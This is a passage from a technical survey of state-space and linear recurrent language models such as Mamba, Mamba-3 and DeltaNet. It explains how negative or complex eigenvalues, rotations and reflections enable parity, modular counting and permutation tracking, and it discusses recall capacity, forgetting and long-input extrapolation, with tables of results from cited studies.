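With λ = 0.9 and b = 1, the state climbs towards 10. From the 94th token on, it rounds to 10.000, so at three decimal places no readout can distinguish odd counts from even ones. With λ = 1, the state is the count, which determines the parity. But the count eventually becomes too large to store in any fixed number of bits, and the readout would have to approximate a function that alternates between two values from each whole number to the next.

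Adding layers doesn't help, because once the first layer's output stops changing, the second layer also receives identical inputs, and the same argument applies. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent network with finitely many layers and finite precision can solve parity at every length only if, in some layer, some token's transition matrix has a negative or complex eigenvalue. The theorem also covers non-diagonal matrices. A model with only positive eigenvalues could still solve parity up to some fixed length, and a model with negative ones may not learn the task.

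### Counting modulo 3 needs a rotation

To count 1s modulo 3, a mode has to pass through three distinct values and return to where it started. Multiplying a complex mode by ω = e^(2πi/3) at each 1 turns it by 120 degrees, so it visits the corners of a triangle. For a state that starts at zero, the update at each 1 is

h_t = ωh_(t-1) + (ω − 1)

which runs through 0, ω − 1 and ω² − 1 and then returns to 0.

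A real eigenvalue, even a negative one, can't do this. On a long run of 1s its powers either settle or alternate in sign, so in finite precision the state ends up taking at most two values. Depth complicates the argument because a second layer may receive two alternating inputs, so its behaviour depends on the product of two transition matrices, and a third layer may receive a repeating pattern of four inputs. Grazzi and colleagues prove that, when m is not a power of two, a finite-precision network can count modulo m only if in some layer i a product of 2^(i−1) transition matrices has an eigenvalue with a non-zero imaginary part.

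Products of real diagonal matrices are real and diagonal. A Mamba with real eigenvalues therefore cannot count modulo 3 for sequences of arbitrary length, regardless of its depth or the signs of its eigenvalues. Non-diagonal matrices can avoid this limit because two reflections in different lines combine into a rotation. Grazzi and colleagues show that two layers whose transition matrices are all reflections can add modulo any m.

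### Extending the range of a trained model's eigenvalues

Grazzi and colleagues replaced Mamba's eigenvalue, e^(Δa), with 2e^(Δa) − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. They made a similar change to DeltaNet, a model that partly erases what its state holds along a key vector k before writing there. DeltaNet's transition matrix is I − βkkᵀ, where k has length 1 and β lies between 0 and 1. One eigenvalue is 1 − β and the rest are 1. Doubling β lets that first eigenvalue go as low as −1, where the matrix is a reflection.

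The models were trained on sequences of 3 to 40 tokens and tested on sequences of 40 to 256. The table gives the best score from three runs, where 0 is the score for guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Model and range of eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 0 to 1 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 12.3 |
| Mamba, −1 to 1 | 100.0 | 24.1 | 11.6 |
| DeltaNet, 0 to 1 | 1.7 | 31.4 | 19.4 |
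| DeltaNet, −1 to 1 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 26.0 |

The results fit the theory closely. Negative eigenvalues are enough for both models to solve parity, but only DeltaNet, whose matrices are not diagonal, nearly solves bracket-free arithmetic. Arithmetic with brackets is outside the class of problems the theorems cover.

With this change, language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters trained stably on 100 billion tokens, with slightly worse validation perplexity. DeltaNet's predictions improved on code and mathematics, where tracking a state plausibly matters more.

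The change also alters how an analyst should read the gate. In ordinary Mamba, a larger step always erases more. With the new formula, a mode with a rate of −1 has an eigenvalue of 0.98 at a step size of 0.01, 0 at 0.69 and −0.90 at 3. A step of 0.69 therefore clears the mode, while a step of 3 keeps 90 per cent of it with the sign reversed. The gain is still the product of the eigenvalues, but the accumulated step size no longer determines it.

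### How Mamba-3 rotates its state

For a Mamba-3 head, write α_t for the decay at token t and R_t for the rotations of all its pairs of coordinates. Leaving out the term for the previous token's input, the recurrence is

h_t = α_t R_t h_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t x_t

Computing it in this form would be slow, so Lahoti and colleagues change coordinates. Let Q_t be the product of all rotations up to token t, and let g_t = Q_t⁻¹h_t. Substituting gives

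g_t = α_t g_(t-1) + Δ_t (Q_t⁻¹B_t) x_t

y_t = (Q_t⁻¹C_t)ᵀ g_t

The state g_t only decays, as in Mamba-2, and the rotations now act on B and C. An input at position s reaches the output at position t through C_tᵀQ_tQ_s⁻¹B_s, which turns each pair by the sum of its angles from s + 1 to t. Phase therefore accumulates over the text the same way step size does. In the rotary position encodings of Transformers, the angles instead follow a fixed schedule, so the total rotation depends only on the distance between the two tokens.

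In *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, Fujii and Yamakita (2026) write the angle at each token as Δ_t·π·tanh(u_t), where u_t is a linear function of the token's features. Since tanh stays below 1, a half turn requires a step size above 1. With a decay rate of −1, that step would erase at least 63 per cent of the state. A head that tracks parity therefore needs a much slower decay rate on tokens that trigger a half turn. At a rate of −0.001, a half turn erases about 0.1 per cent of the state.

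Lahoti and colleagues tested the rotations on the same three tasks. Mamba-3 scored 100 on parity, 98.5 on arithmetic and 87.8 on arithmetic with brackets, but below 3 on all three without rotation. With fixed angles it did little better, scoring 1.6, 20.7 and 2.6. This is expected, because a mode that turns by the same angle at every token records how many tokens have passed, not how many were 1s. Gated DeltaNet with its eigenvalues extended to −1 matched Mamba-3 on parity and did slightly better on the other two tasks, so rotation is one of several ways to track a state.

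### Mamba-3 as a damped oscillator

Liang and Song ask whether the benefit comes from the oscillation itself or merely from linking two coordinates. They rewrite the rotation as an equation from mechanics. Within one token, a pair of coordinates H and P with decay rate a and angular frequency ν follows

H′ = −aH − νP

P′ = νH − aP

Differentiate the first equation, put in P′ from the second, and use the first again to replace νP by −H′ − aH. The result is

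H″ + 2aH′ + (a² + ν²)H = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. Its damping ratio, a/√(a² + ν²), is below 1 whenever ν is not zero, so the pair oscillates as it decays. The mode with magnitude 0.98 and phase π/10 from the opening examples has a ratio of about 0.06, so it is very lightly damped.

The rewriting adds no information about a single mode beyond its eigenvalue, but Liang and Song use it to build a family of controls. They replace a² + ν² with a² − κ, which makes the two continuous eigenvalues −a ± √κ. Negative κ gives an oscillator, zero κ gives critical damping, and κ between 0 and a² gives overdamping, where the pair decays at two different rates without oscillating. All three versions link two coordinates and have the same state size, inputs and readout.

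They trained each version on sequences whose maximum length grew to 160 and tested it at length 224, choosing the best of eight learning rates on validation data. The scale is the same as before.

| Model | Parity | Counting modulo 3 | Arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 36.8 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 3.0 | 0.8 | 49.0 |
| Mamba-3 with fixed rotation | 4.1 | 0.9 | 25.5 |
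| Overdamped | 3.3 | 0.6 | 81.6 |
| Critically damped | 3.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Underdamped (Mamba-3) | 100.0 | 95.3 | 95.7 |

For parity and counting modulo 3, linking two coordinates helps only if the pair can oscillate and its phase can depend on the token.

Liang and Song relate this to how long the modes last. If the natural frequency √(a² + ν²) is fixed, critical damping makes the state fade fastest, and overdamping leaves only the slower of the two modes. But a trained model doesn't have to keep it fixed, and the slow overdamped mode can outlast an oscillating one. With a natural frequency of 1, the slow mode decays at a rate of 0.27 when a = 2, while an oscillator with a = 0.5 decays at 0.5. The theorems of Grazzi and colleagues explain the failures more directly, since a model cannot solve parity on repetitions of a token whose eigenvalues are all positive, however slowly its modes fade.

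The score of 81.6 for overdamping on arithmetic needs a different explanation. In the equations for the controls, the eigenvectors depend on a and κ, so they change from token to token, and multiplying the tokens' transition matrices doesn't simply multiply their eigenvalues. Take a token with decay rates of 1 and 2 and a step of 1.2, followed by one with rates of 10 and 20 and a step of 0.12. Each has eigenvalues of 0.30 and 0.09, yet their product has an eigenvalue of about −0.6. Alternating tokens can therefore produce a sign change that neither produces alone, and arithmetic alternates digits with operators. This can't fully explain the score, because the critically damped version can do the same and scored 2.0. Scores on this task also vary between studies. Mamba-3 without rotation scored 49.0 here and 1.5 in the study by Lahoti and colleagues.

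#### Modes with a readable meaning

In the parity model that Liang and Song trained, one pair of coordinates learned to turn by 0.50 degrees at each 0 and 179.51 degrees at each 1. In their modulo-3 model, one pair learned to turn by 0.21 and 119.78 degrees. These are almost exactly the angles in the constructions above, and they are better evidence for a nameable mode than anything found so far in a language model. The phase of the parity pair represents whether the count of 1s is odd.

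Liang and Song selected these pairs and do not claim that every pair behaves like this. They also did not intervene on the pairs. To test whether the model uses a pair, one could rotate its state by 180 degrees halfway through a string and check whether all later answers flip.

The small errors may matter too. If the rotation for each 1 falls short by 0.49 degrees, the error reaches 90 degrees after about 184 consecutive 1s, and after that this pair alone would indicate the wrong answer. A learned rotation can therefore solve parity very well at the tested length without solving it at every length.

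### Rotation in language models

Text contains no obvious parity problem, so whether rotation helps there has to be tested. Liang and Song trained Mamba-3 models with and without rotation on 100 billion tokens of web text, using contexts of about 2,000 tokens. In the models with rotation, half of the coordinates rotated.

| Measure | 187M, without | 187M, with | 444M, without | 444M, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
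| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 16.32 | 16.18 | 12.68 | 12.60 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA (lower is better) | 38.0 | 33.0 | 18.4 | 17.2 |
| Average accuracy on standard tasks | 43.6 | 43.4 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Average score on LongBench-E | 9.8 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 13.2 |

In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage, which usually depends on more than the final sentence. LongBench-E is a collection of tasks with long inputs. On PG-19, a set of books, the models with rotation had lower perplexity at every tested length from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens, and the gap widened with length, especially for the larger model.

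The benefit in these runs is modest, and with only one model reported for each setting, it is hard to say how much of it would recur. The largest gain, on LongBench-E at 444 million parameters, comes entirely from few-shot learning and code completion. Scores for counting and retrieving passages fell slightly, although those are the tasks that better long-range memory should help most.

#### Disturbing the phases of trained models

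Liang and Song then altered two pretrained Mamba-3 models with 1.5 billion parameters. One is the standard SISO (single input, single output) version, in which each channel of a head writes one input along one vector B at each token. The other is the MIMO (multiple inputs, multiple outputs) version, in which B, C and the input each have several columns (four in the models of Lahoti and colleagues), so the model makes several writes to the same state and several reads from it at each token. MIMO does more computation per token without enlarging the state.

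Liang and Song first removed rotation from consecutive groups of layers. Accuracy on LAMBADA fell substantially for many groups, while accuracy on completing factual relations, such as naming the capital of a country, changed little and sometimes rose. They conclude that phase matters most for using context. But they ran no comparison with decay on these tasks. A model could answer factual questions mostly from weights outside the recurrence, so other damage to the recurrence might have produced the same contrast.

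The next experiment did include a comparison with decay. They applied four changes to all layers throughout a text from PG-19:

- Removal sets every angle to zero.
- Reversal flips the sign of every angle.
- Shuffling keeps the angles computed at each token but assigns them to different pairs within the head.
- Decay permutation leaves the phases alone and exchanges decay rates between the heads of a layer.

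The table shows how many times higher the perplexity became. The unaltered models had perplexities of about 21 at all three lengths.

| Model and change | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISO, decay permuted | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| SISO, phases shuffled | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| SISO, phases removed | 3.2 | 13.3 | 41.3 |
| SISO, phases reversed | 7.2 | 27.9 | 74.1 |
| MIMO, decay permuted | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
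| MIMO, phases shuffled | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| MIMO, phases removed | 9.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| MIMO, phases reversed | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

These results show that the trained models use their phases and that it matters which pair turns by which angle, but not that phase matters more than decay in general. Permuting decay rates does little harm if the heads in a layer have similar rates, which might be why it barely affected MIMO. A fair comparison would remove the token-dependence of the decay as completely as it removes the phase.

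The two models also respond in different ways. In SISO the damage from every phase intervention grows steeply with length, while in MIMO it mostly levels off. Reversal is the worst intervention for SISO, but removal is the worst for MIMO. A little algebra helps here. When a pair has turned by φ between writing and reading, its contribution is

cos φ (c₁b₁ + c₂b₂) + sin φ (c₂b₁ − c₁b₂)

where b₁, b₂ and c₁, c₂ are its entries of B and C. Removal sets cos φ to 1 and sin φ to 0. Reversal keeps the cosine term and flips only the sine term. (The sign of a phase is a free convention only if one also reflects B and C, which this intervention does not do.) The milder effect of reversal in MIMO suggests that it relies more on the cosine terms than SISO does, although Liang and Song did not measure the terms separately.

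#### What happens to the state

Liang and Song suggest that the damage occurs because a layer's state can become very large if the layer keeps writing in the same direction. With a constant input u and an eigenvalue ρe^(iθ), the state settles at a size of |u|/|1 − ρe^(iθ)|. For ρ = 0.99, this is 100 times the input without rotation, but only 3.2 times with a phase of π/10, because successive contributions point in different directions and largely cancel.

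The same effect appears in the trained models but is much weaker. Removing the phases made what each token adds more closely aligned with what the state retains. Over 64,000 tokens, the cosine similarity between the two rose from 0.29 to 0.47 in SISO and from 0.24 to 0.50 in MIMO, while the typical size of the state rose by 24 and 20 per cent, respectively. Growth this small seems unlikely to multiply perplexity by 41 or 15 on its own. The change in direction probably does more harm, since the readout then receives old information at angles it was not trained on.

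A further experiment supports this reading. Liang and Song processed 64,000-token texts normally until the last 100 tokens and then removed the rotation from B, from C or from both.

| Rotation removed from | SISO, perplexity ratio | MIMO, perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| B only | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| C only | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| Both | 2.1 | 2.9 |

Removing the rotation from both B and C did less damage than removing it from only one. If B loses its rotation and C keeps it, the two differ by the whole angle accumulated since the start of the text, so the layer reads even the most recent tokens in the wrong direction. If both lose it, they are aligned again for anything written within the last 100 tokens, although older information stays misaligned. Most of the harm from removing only one rotation therefore comes from the mismatch between writing and reading, not from the loss of oscillation.

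#### Damage is not evidence of necessity

At 64,000 tokens, removing the phases makes the SISO model's perplexity 41 times higher. But the models that Liang and Song trained without any rotation remained stable at that length and were only somewhat worse than their counterparts with rotation, so the increase doesn't show that Mamba-3 needs rotation to process long texts.

Removing rotations from a trained model shows that its other weights have adapted to them, while training without rotation shows that a model can learn another way of doing nearly as well. Liang and Song say that stable performance on long texts does not require oscillation, and that they do not know how the models without it achieve this. The comparison is inexact because the models trained from scratch are smaller than the pretrained ones, but it is still good reason to doubt any claim that a mechanism is necessary when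 the only evidence is the damage from removing it.

The evidence for necessity is much stronger for state tracking, because both kinds of experiment agree with a proof. Models trained without token-dependent rotation or negative eigenvalues fail at parity, and Grazzi and colleagues show why no amount of training would let them solve it at every length.

### When the order of updates matters

Rotations in the same plane commute, so turning by 30 degrees and then by 50 gives the same result as turning by 50 and then by 30. Diagonal matrices commute too. This is an obstacle to tracking many states that depend on the order of the inputs, but not to tracking parity or counts, which depend only on the total.

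If a ball starts under the first of three cups, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 moves it to cup 3. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to cup 2. Transitions that commute have the same combined effect in either order, so they cannot represent both swaps correctly. The layer as a whole is still sensitive to order, because later gates act on earlier inputs. Stacking layers with nonlinear functions between them allows more, though there is probably a limit to what depth can achieve.

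The standard test uses S5, the group of all 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The model reads a sequence of rearrangements and reports their combined effect after each one. Fujii and Yamakita summarise the theory, which sorts problems by the circuits that can solve them. Tracking S5 is as hard as any problem in NC¹, whose circuits grow deeper as the input gets longer. If their numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length, diagonal state-space models and fixed-depth Transformers belong to TC⁰, whose circuits have constant depth. Most theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. If so, these models cannot track S5 exactly at every length. Complex eigenvalues don't change this, because the matrices remain diagonal.

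#### Adding a reflection

A reflection can represent a swap. With k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix I − 2kkᵀ exchanges the two coordinates of the state. Reflections with different vectors k generally do not commute. Grazzi and colleagues found that one layer of DeltaNet with the extended range learned to track S5 when every input was a swap or left the order unchanged, while five layers with the original range barely generalised beyond the training length. Rearranging n objects can take n − 1 reflections, so performance dropped when the inputs included all rearrangements, and no model got whole sequences right at length 30. Spreading each rearrangement over four tokens let five layers of the extended DeltaNet track about 50 rearrangements.

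Fujii and Yamakita add one reflection-like term per token to Mamba-3. The transition matrix of a head becomes

A_t = d_t I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ

where d_t is the usual decay, and the token determines β_t, between 0 and 2, and the unit vector k_t. Two such matrices commute only if their vectors are parallel or at right angles, or if one of the β values is zero.

They trained one-block models on swaps of neighbouring objects and on a simulated shell game. In the game, a model sees where the ball starts and then up to 16 swaps of five identical cups, and has to reach for the cup hiding the ball. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

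| Model | Addition modulo 5, length 64 | Swaps, length 64 | Swaps, length 128 | Shell game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3, 1 block | 99.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 43.3 |
| Mamba-3, 2 blocks | 100.0 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 57.6 |
| Mamba-3, 4 blocks | 100.0 | 52.9 | 2.3 | 74.7 |
| Mamba-3 with reflection, 1 block | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet, extended range | 84.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.6 |

With one block, standard Mamba-3 adds modulo 5 almost perfectly, as its rotations should allow, but does no better than guessing on swaps. More blocks help at the training length, but the improvement almost vanishes at twice that length, so the deeper models had not learned a general rule for combining swaps. Gated DeltaNet's shell-game score is the average of two perfect runs and one complete failure. The test also suits the new term, because each swap needs exactly one reflection per token. Fujii and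 Yamakita did not test arbitrary rearrangements.

The extended model's accuracy declined on sequences much longer than 128 swaps when it used rotation, but stayed perfect up to 512 swaps in all five runs when rotation was switched off. In a shell game with irregular timing, the model scored 95.7 per cent after 128 swaps without rotation and 87.8 per cent with it. Fujii and Yamakita suggest that rotation adds a dependence on phase that the task does not need.

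Another possible weakness is that nothing in the formula prevents the state from growing on tokens where β_t exceeds 1 + d_t. Along k_t, the formula multiplies the state by d_t − β_t, which is below −1 on those tokens. Gated DeltaNet instead multiplies its decay and its reflection together, which keeps its factor between −1 and 1.

#### Rotation from two reflections

A related design builds rotation out of reflections. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which extends Gated DeltaNet by giving each coordinate its own decay. Its transition matrix is (I − βkkᵀ)D, where the diagonal matrix D contains the decays. Liang and Song prove that if β and all the decays lie between 0 and 1, every eigenvalue of this matrix does too. By the theorem above, KDA in this form therefore cannot solve parity at every length.

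*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) widens both ranges, letting β reach 2 and the decays be negative. Liang and Song work through the two-dimensional case. With β = 2, k = (cos(θ/2), sin(θ/2)) and decays of α and 1, where α is negative, the matrix equals a rotation by θ applied after scaling the first coordinate by −α. The rotation combines two reflections, one from the negative decay and one from the key vector. If α = −1, the matrix is a pure rotation by θ, so a key at 60 degrees gives the 120-degree turn needed to count modulo 3.

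For other values of α, the phase of the mode differs from the angle θ. With α = −0.25 and θ = 120 degrees, the eigenvalues have magnitude 0.5 and phase 129 degrees. With the same α and θ = 30 degrees, they are real, so nothing oscillates. An analyst therefore has to compute the eigenvalues from both the gate and the key.

Even then, multiplying the eigenvalues along a text does not give a gain, because the eigenvectors change direction with the key, as they do in Gated DeltaNet. This also lets these models track the order of swaps. An analyst can still follow a particular input by multiplying the full matrices, but can't divide the state into components that stay the same throughout the text.

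## Recall, forgetting and inputs longer than those in training

Tracking parity requires a model to keep one value up to date, while associative recall requires it to store many facts and return the right one on request. A mode's gain determines how much of an earlier input remains in Mamba's state, but not whether the model can distinguish that input from everything else stored there.

### How Mamba stores pairs

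MQAR lists keys with their values and then repeats some of the keys. After "cat 6 dog 3 fox 7", for instance, the model has to answer 3 when it meets "dog" again. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) work out how a Mamba layer solves this task. They first simplify the layer by removing its gates, step sizes and nonlinear functions and setting every eigenvalue to 1, so that nothing in the state decays. What remains is the short convolution and the update

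H_t = H_(t-1) + x_t B_tᵀ

y_t = H_t C_t

Here x_t contains all the layer's channels after the convolution, and the state H_t is a table with a row for each channel and a column for each state coordinate.

The convolution needs to span only two tokens. It places a copy of the previous token beside the current one, so when the layer reads the 3 in "dog 3", it has both the key and the value. The layer computes B_t from the key and adds the pair to the table as the product x_t B_tᵀ. When "dog" appears again as a query, the layer computes C_t from the current token. The output is the sum of all stored values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query. If the vectors for different keys are at right angles, every term is zero except the one for "dog", and the answer is 3.

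Keeping all keys exactly at right angles would take as many state coordinates as there are keys. A real layer has far fewer, so its keys can only be nearly at right angles. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that a space can hold a very large number of such vectors, because the dimensions required grow only with the logarithm of the number of vectors. Each stored pair other than the one being looked up then adds a small error to the answer. Koren and colleagues compare the result to a hash table, which stores entries from a huge range of possible keys in a small number of slots.

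They could not check this by looking for particular weights, because rotating the embeddings and undoing the rotation in the next matrix leaves the function unchanged. Instead, they multiplied the weight matrices into two products that these rotations do not affect. One product shows which stored token a query is compared with, and the other shows which stored token reaches the output. In a simplified layer trained on MQAR, both products had almost exactly the predicted structure. A layer with only the convolution and the recurrence solved the task nearly perfectly, but failed completely without the convolution.

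The state itself looked like random numbers. Koren and colleagues multiplied it on one side by the matrices that turn a query into C_t, and on the other by the matrices that turn the state into an output. This produced a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, whose large entries marked the pairs from the context.

Each pair is therefore spread over all the state coordinates. A list of timescales would show how long "dog 3" lasts but not where it is stored. In an ordinary Mamba layer, the pair doesn't even have a single lifetime, because the coordinates fade at different rates. As a pair ages, it becomes fainter and its key depends on fewer coordinates, which makes the key easier to confuse with others. The evidence that ordinary Mamba uses the same table is indirect, since this method of reading the state applies to the simplified layer.

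### How many pairs fit

Koren and colleagues derive a formula for the probability of a correct answer:

p ≈ Φ( √(ND / (aF + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

F is the number of pairs, N the number of state coordinates per channel, D the embedding size and V the vocabulary size. The constant a is 1 for a single query and about 5/4 for MQAR, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first square root is the strength of the right answer relative to the typical error. The second is roughly the largest of V random errors, which the right answer must exceed.

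The formula gives these predictions for MQAR:

| Pairs | N | D | Vocabulary | Correct answers (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 | 95 |
| 16 | 16 | 64 | 50,000 | 75 |
| 64 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 64 | 32 | 64 | 1,024 | 71 |
| 64 | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 81 |

Quadrupling the number of pairs hurts recall much more than making the vocabulary 49 times larger. For reliable recall, the product ND has to grow in proportion to the number of pairs but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Koren and colleagues also prove that every recurrent model with a fixed-size state and fixed numerical precision has a limit of this form, so a better circuit could improve only the constant factor.

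Trained simplified layers followed the formula closely, including in tests with vocabularies of up to 50,000 and contexts of up to 4,000 tokens. Each result was the best of several random seeds, so the formula describes what a layer can learn rather than what it usually learns. Increasing the number of layers had the same effect as increasing N by the same factor. Ordinary Mamba layers followed a curve of the same shape, but the constant a had to be roughly halved to fit the data. This suggests that they have the same bottleneck and use their state somewhat better, though a fitted curve is weaker evidence than a prediction made without adjustment.

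The formula leaves out decay, but the same reasoning extends to it. If every mode has an eigenvalue of 0.99 and the model reads a long list of two-token pairs, the errors from older pairs fade along with the pairs themselves, and the total error is about that of 25 fresh pairs. The latest pair is then about as easy to recall as if the state held only 25 pairs without decay. A pair from 100 tokens ago has shrunk to 37 per cent of its original size, and recalling it is about as hard as if the state held 190 pairs without decay. Decay improves recall of recent pairs at the expense of old ones, so a longer timescale can make recall worse when the facts that matter are recent.

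### When the question comes first

Limited capacity is a problem for a model that has to store a whole document before seeing the question. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) removes this problem by putting the question first. The model reads a name, then a phone book, and then has to give that person's number, so it needs to keep only ten digits. Two Mamba-2 language models, with 8 billion and 7.3 billion parameters, still did worse as the phone book grew. Inserting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phone books.

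Yarden and colleagues trace the failure to the gates. A layer can take a larger step at the right entry only if the features of that entry's tokens already reflect that the question was about it. Earlier layers have to carry that information forward from the start of the text. When the word "target" was present, linear classifiers trained on the features could separate the right entry from the others within one or two layers. Without the word, they reached their full accuracy only after nearly ten layers. The same distinction appeared later in the step sizes, emerging gradually over about ten more layers.

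They also changed the step sizes and measured the effect on the answer, which the studies of reading times and market data had not done. They changed them only at the ten digits of the right number:

- Copying the step sizes from the text with "target" into the text without it raised accuracy almost to the level of the first text.
- Copying them in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to the level of the text without "target".
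- Multiplying the original step sizes by a large enough constant made the answers nearly perfect, and shrinking them made nearly all the answers wrong.

Copying the step sizes into the first layer, then the first two, and so on, showed that most of the improvement came from the early and middle layers. Some of these layers update their states before their own gates reflect which entry matters. Copying all of a token's features, which also changes B and C, gave a similar pattern, so poorly set step sizes seem to be the main problem in these layers.

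This is strong evidence that the model's answer depends on the step sizes at a few tokens. It is less clear how a larger step helps, because a larger step both writes more to the state and erases more of it. Suppose the intervention raises the step at each digit from 0.05 to 0.5. In a head with a rate of −1, the first digit enters the state ten times as strongly, but the next nine digits erase so much that it ends up about a sixth as strong as it would without the intervention. In a head with a rate of −0.1, it ends up nearly seven times as strong. The benefit for the early digits therefore probably comes from heads that decay slowly.

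The results also don't rule out capacity as part of the problem. If the gates don't treat the other entries as irrelevant, the layer stores those too, and they all interfere with recall of the right number, as in the recall formula. A poor gate can therefore use up capacity that would otherwise be sufficient. The architecture also doesn't fully explain the delay. The step size starts from a linear function of the token's features, so a gate could have used the distinction in any layer where a linear classifier found it, but training evidently didn't give the gates the weights to do so.

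### What Mamba forgets

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) test which parts of ordinary text can be recovered from the state. They ran pretrained Mamba models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters on passages of 4 to 256 tokens. They then trained a second copy of each model to reproduce the passage from the first copy's final state, including the few recent inputs held by the convolution. For the smallest model, the overlap between original and reconstruction (an F1 score out of 100) fell from 98.6 for 4 tokens to 85.0 for 128 and 66.6 for 256.

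The decoder lost some kinds of token much more often than others. In news text, the smallest model's reconstructions omitted 50.8 per cent of numbers and 35.8 per cent of the tokens in names of organisations, the highest rates for any part of speech and any type of name. The largest model's reconstructions omitted 22.7 and 12.3 per cent. Among nine kinds of text, mathematics problems scored lowest, at 41.6 for 256 tokens, compared with 69.7 for web pages. Tweets in African American Vernacular English scored 59.7, and versions of the same tweets in Standard American English scored 65.3. Random sequences of numbers scored 0.5 at 256 tokens.

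Decay alone cannot explain these differences. Once two neighbouring tokens are in the same mode, later tokens shrink both by the same factor, whether the two are numbers or articles. Any difference must come from how strongly the model writes each token, which modes it uses, how distinctly it encodes the token, or what the decoder does with the state.

The decoder seriously complicates interpretation of the omission rate because it is a language model. It can often fill in "the" or "of" from the surrounding words even if the state no longer contains them, but it cannot guess a telephone number. A token may therefore have a low omission rate because it is predictable, rather than because Mamba remembered it. Hossain and colleagues found that passages with higher perplexity had higher omission rates, which fits this explanation as well as theirs. The omission rate also compares only how often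 a token occurs in the original and in the reconstruction, so a number that reappears in the wrong place counts as remembered.

They propose that rarity in the training data contributes to forgetting. In a sample of that data, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner, such as "the" or "this", occurred about 16,000 times. Rarity probably matters, but rare tokens are also harder to guess and take more information to specify, so a correlation cannot separate these causes. Testing a decoder given the neighbouring words but no state would show how much of the reconstruction comes from guessing.

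If decay were the main cause of forgetting, the earliest tokens should be forgotten most often. Hossain and colleagues report that tokens at the start of a passage were omitted up to six times as often as those at the end, but according to the caption of the plot they cite, errors were more common at later positions. Errors might also accumulate as the decoder writes the passage from left to right. It is therefore unclear from their experiment how much decay contributes to forgetting.

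### Inputs longer than those in training

A recurrent model can process an input of any length, but Mamba models trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens often fail on much longer ones. There are two main explanations. One is that too many steps accumulate over a long text and erase its beginning. The other is that the model's continuous decay rates are at fault.

#### Too much accumulated decay

Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024), in *DeciMamba*, measure how far back a layer reaches by averaging the distances between the last token and all earlier ones, weighting each distance by the absolute value of the corresponding entry in the hidden attention matrix. In language models with 80 million parameters, this average grew with the length of the input but fell rapidly as a fraction of that length.

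They then added up the step sizes in each layer of a 130-million-parameter Mamba. In most layers the total was large and grew in proportion to the input's length. In layers 16 and 17, which reach furthest back, it started small but grew much faster than the length, so the average step was larger in longer inputs. The gates of these layers evidently behave differently on texts longer than those in training. These two layers also best predicted reading times for stories, and were among the five whose recurrence was most important for recalling a number.

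DeciMamba, a method for handling inputs longer than those in training, shortens the input inside the model. From a middle layer onwards, it ranks tokens by their average step size and passes only the highest-ranked ones to the recurrence. In a test of finding a five-digit code, a 130-million-parameter DeciMamba model trained on inputs of 2,000 tokens worked on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, compared with 16,000 for ordinary Mamba. In another test, models had to pick out the document that answered a question. They were trained with 11 documents to choose from. With 100 documents, DeciMamba's accuracy was 37.0 per cent and Mamba's was 5.7 per cent. With 160, both nearly failed, at 5.3 and 0.3 per cent.

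In *LongMamba*, Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025) trace the problem with inputs longer than those in training to particular channels. They call a channel local if it reaches back only a short way and global if it covers the whole training length. When they ran a model trained on 2,000-token inputs on 16,000-token inputs, the global channels they plotted did not reach back any further. Their method changes only the global channels, where it skips tokens with small step sizes so that the state neither decays nor receives input at those tokens. It sets the step-size cut-off for each input length so that the channel's total decay stays close to its value in training.

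This roughly doubled the average score on LongBench-E, from 8.4 to 17.3 for a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters and from 8.2 to 17.3 for a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion. DeciMamba reached 13.4 on the same Mamba model. Ye and colleagues chose the threshold between local and global channels by searching for the best score on the same benchmark, which favours their method. That search cannot account for the whole gain, because every threshold they list for the Mamba-2 model gave at least 14.9.

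The chosen thresholds cast doubt on the word "global". For the Mamba-2 model, a channel counts as global if at least 5 per cent of the first input remains after the training length. For the Mamba model, only 10⁻³⁰ of it has to remain. A channel with 16 modes can meet that threshold even if its slowest mode has an average timescale of about 30 tokens. The method works on this model, but many of the channels it changes may never have carried information across 2,000 tokens.

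Both remedies also do more than reduce decay. If the input is eight times longer and the total decay is to stay the same, LongMamba must remove seven eighths of the accumulated step size. It removes the smallest steps first, so it skips more than seven eighths of the tokens. The state then decays less, but it also stores far fewer tokens, so they interfere less with each other. One could separate the two effects by testing the skipped tokens in two ways, first writing them to the state without decay, then applying the decay without writing them.

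#### The continuous rates

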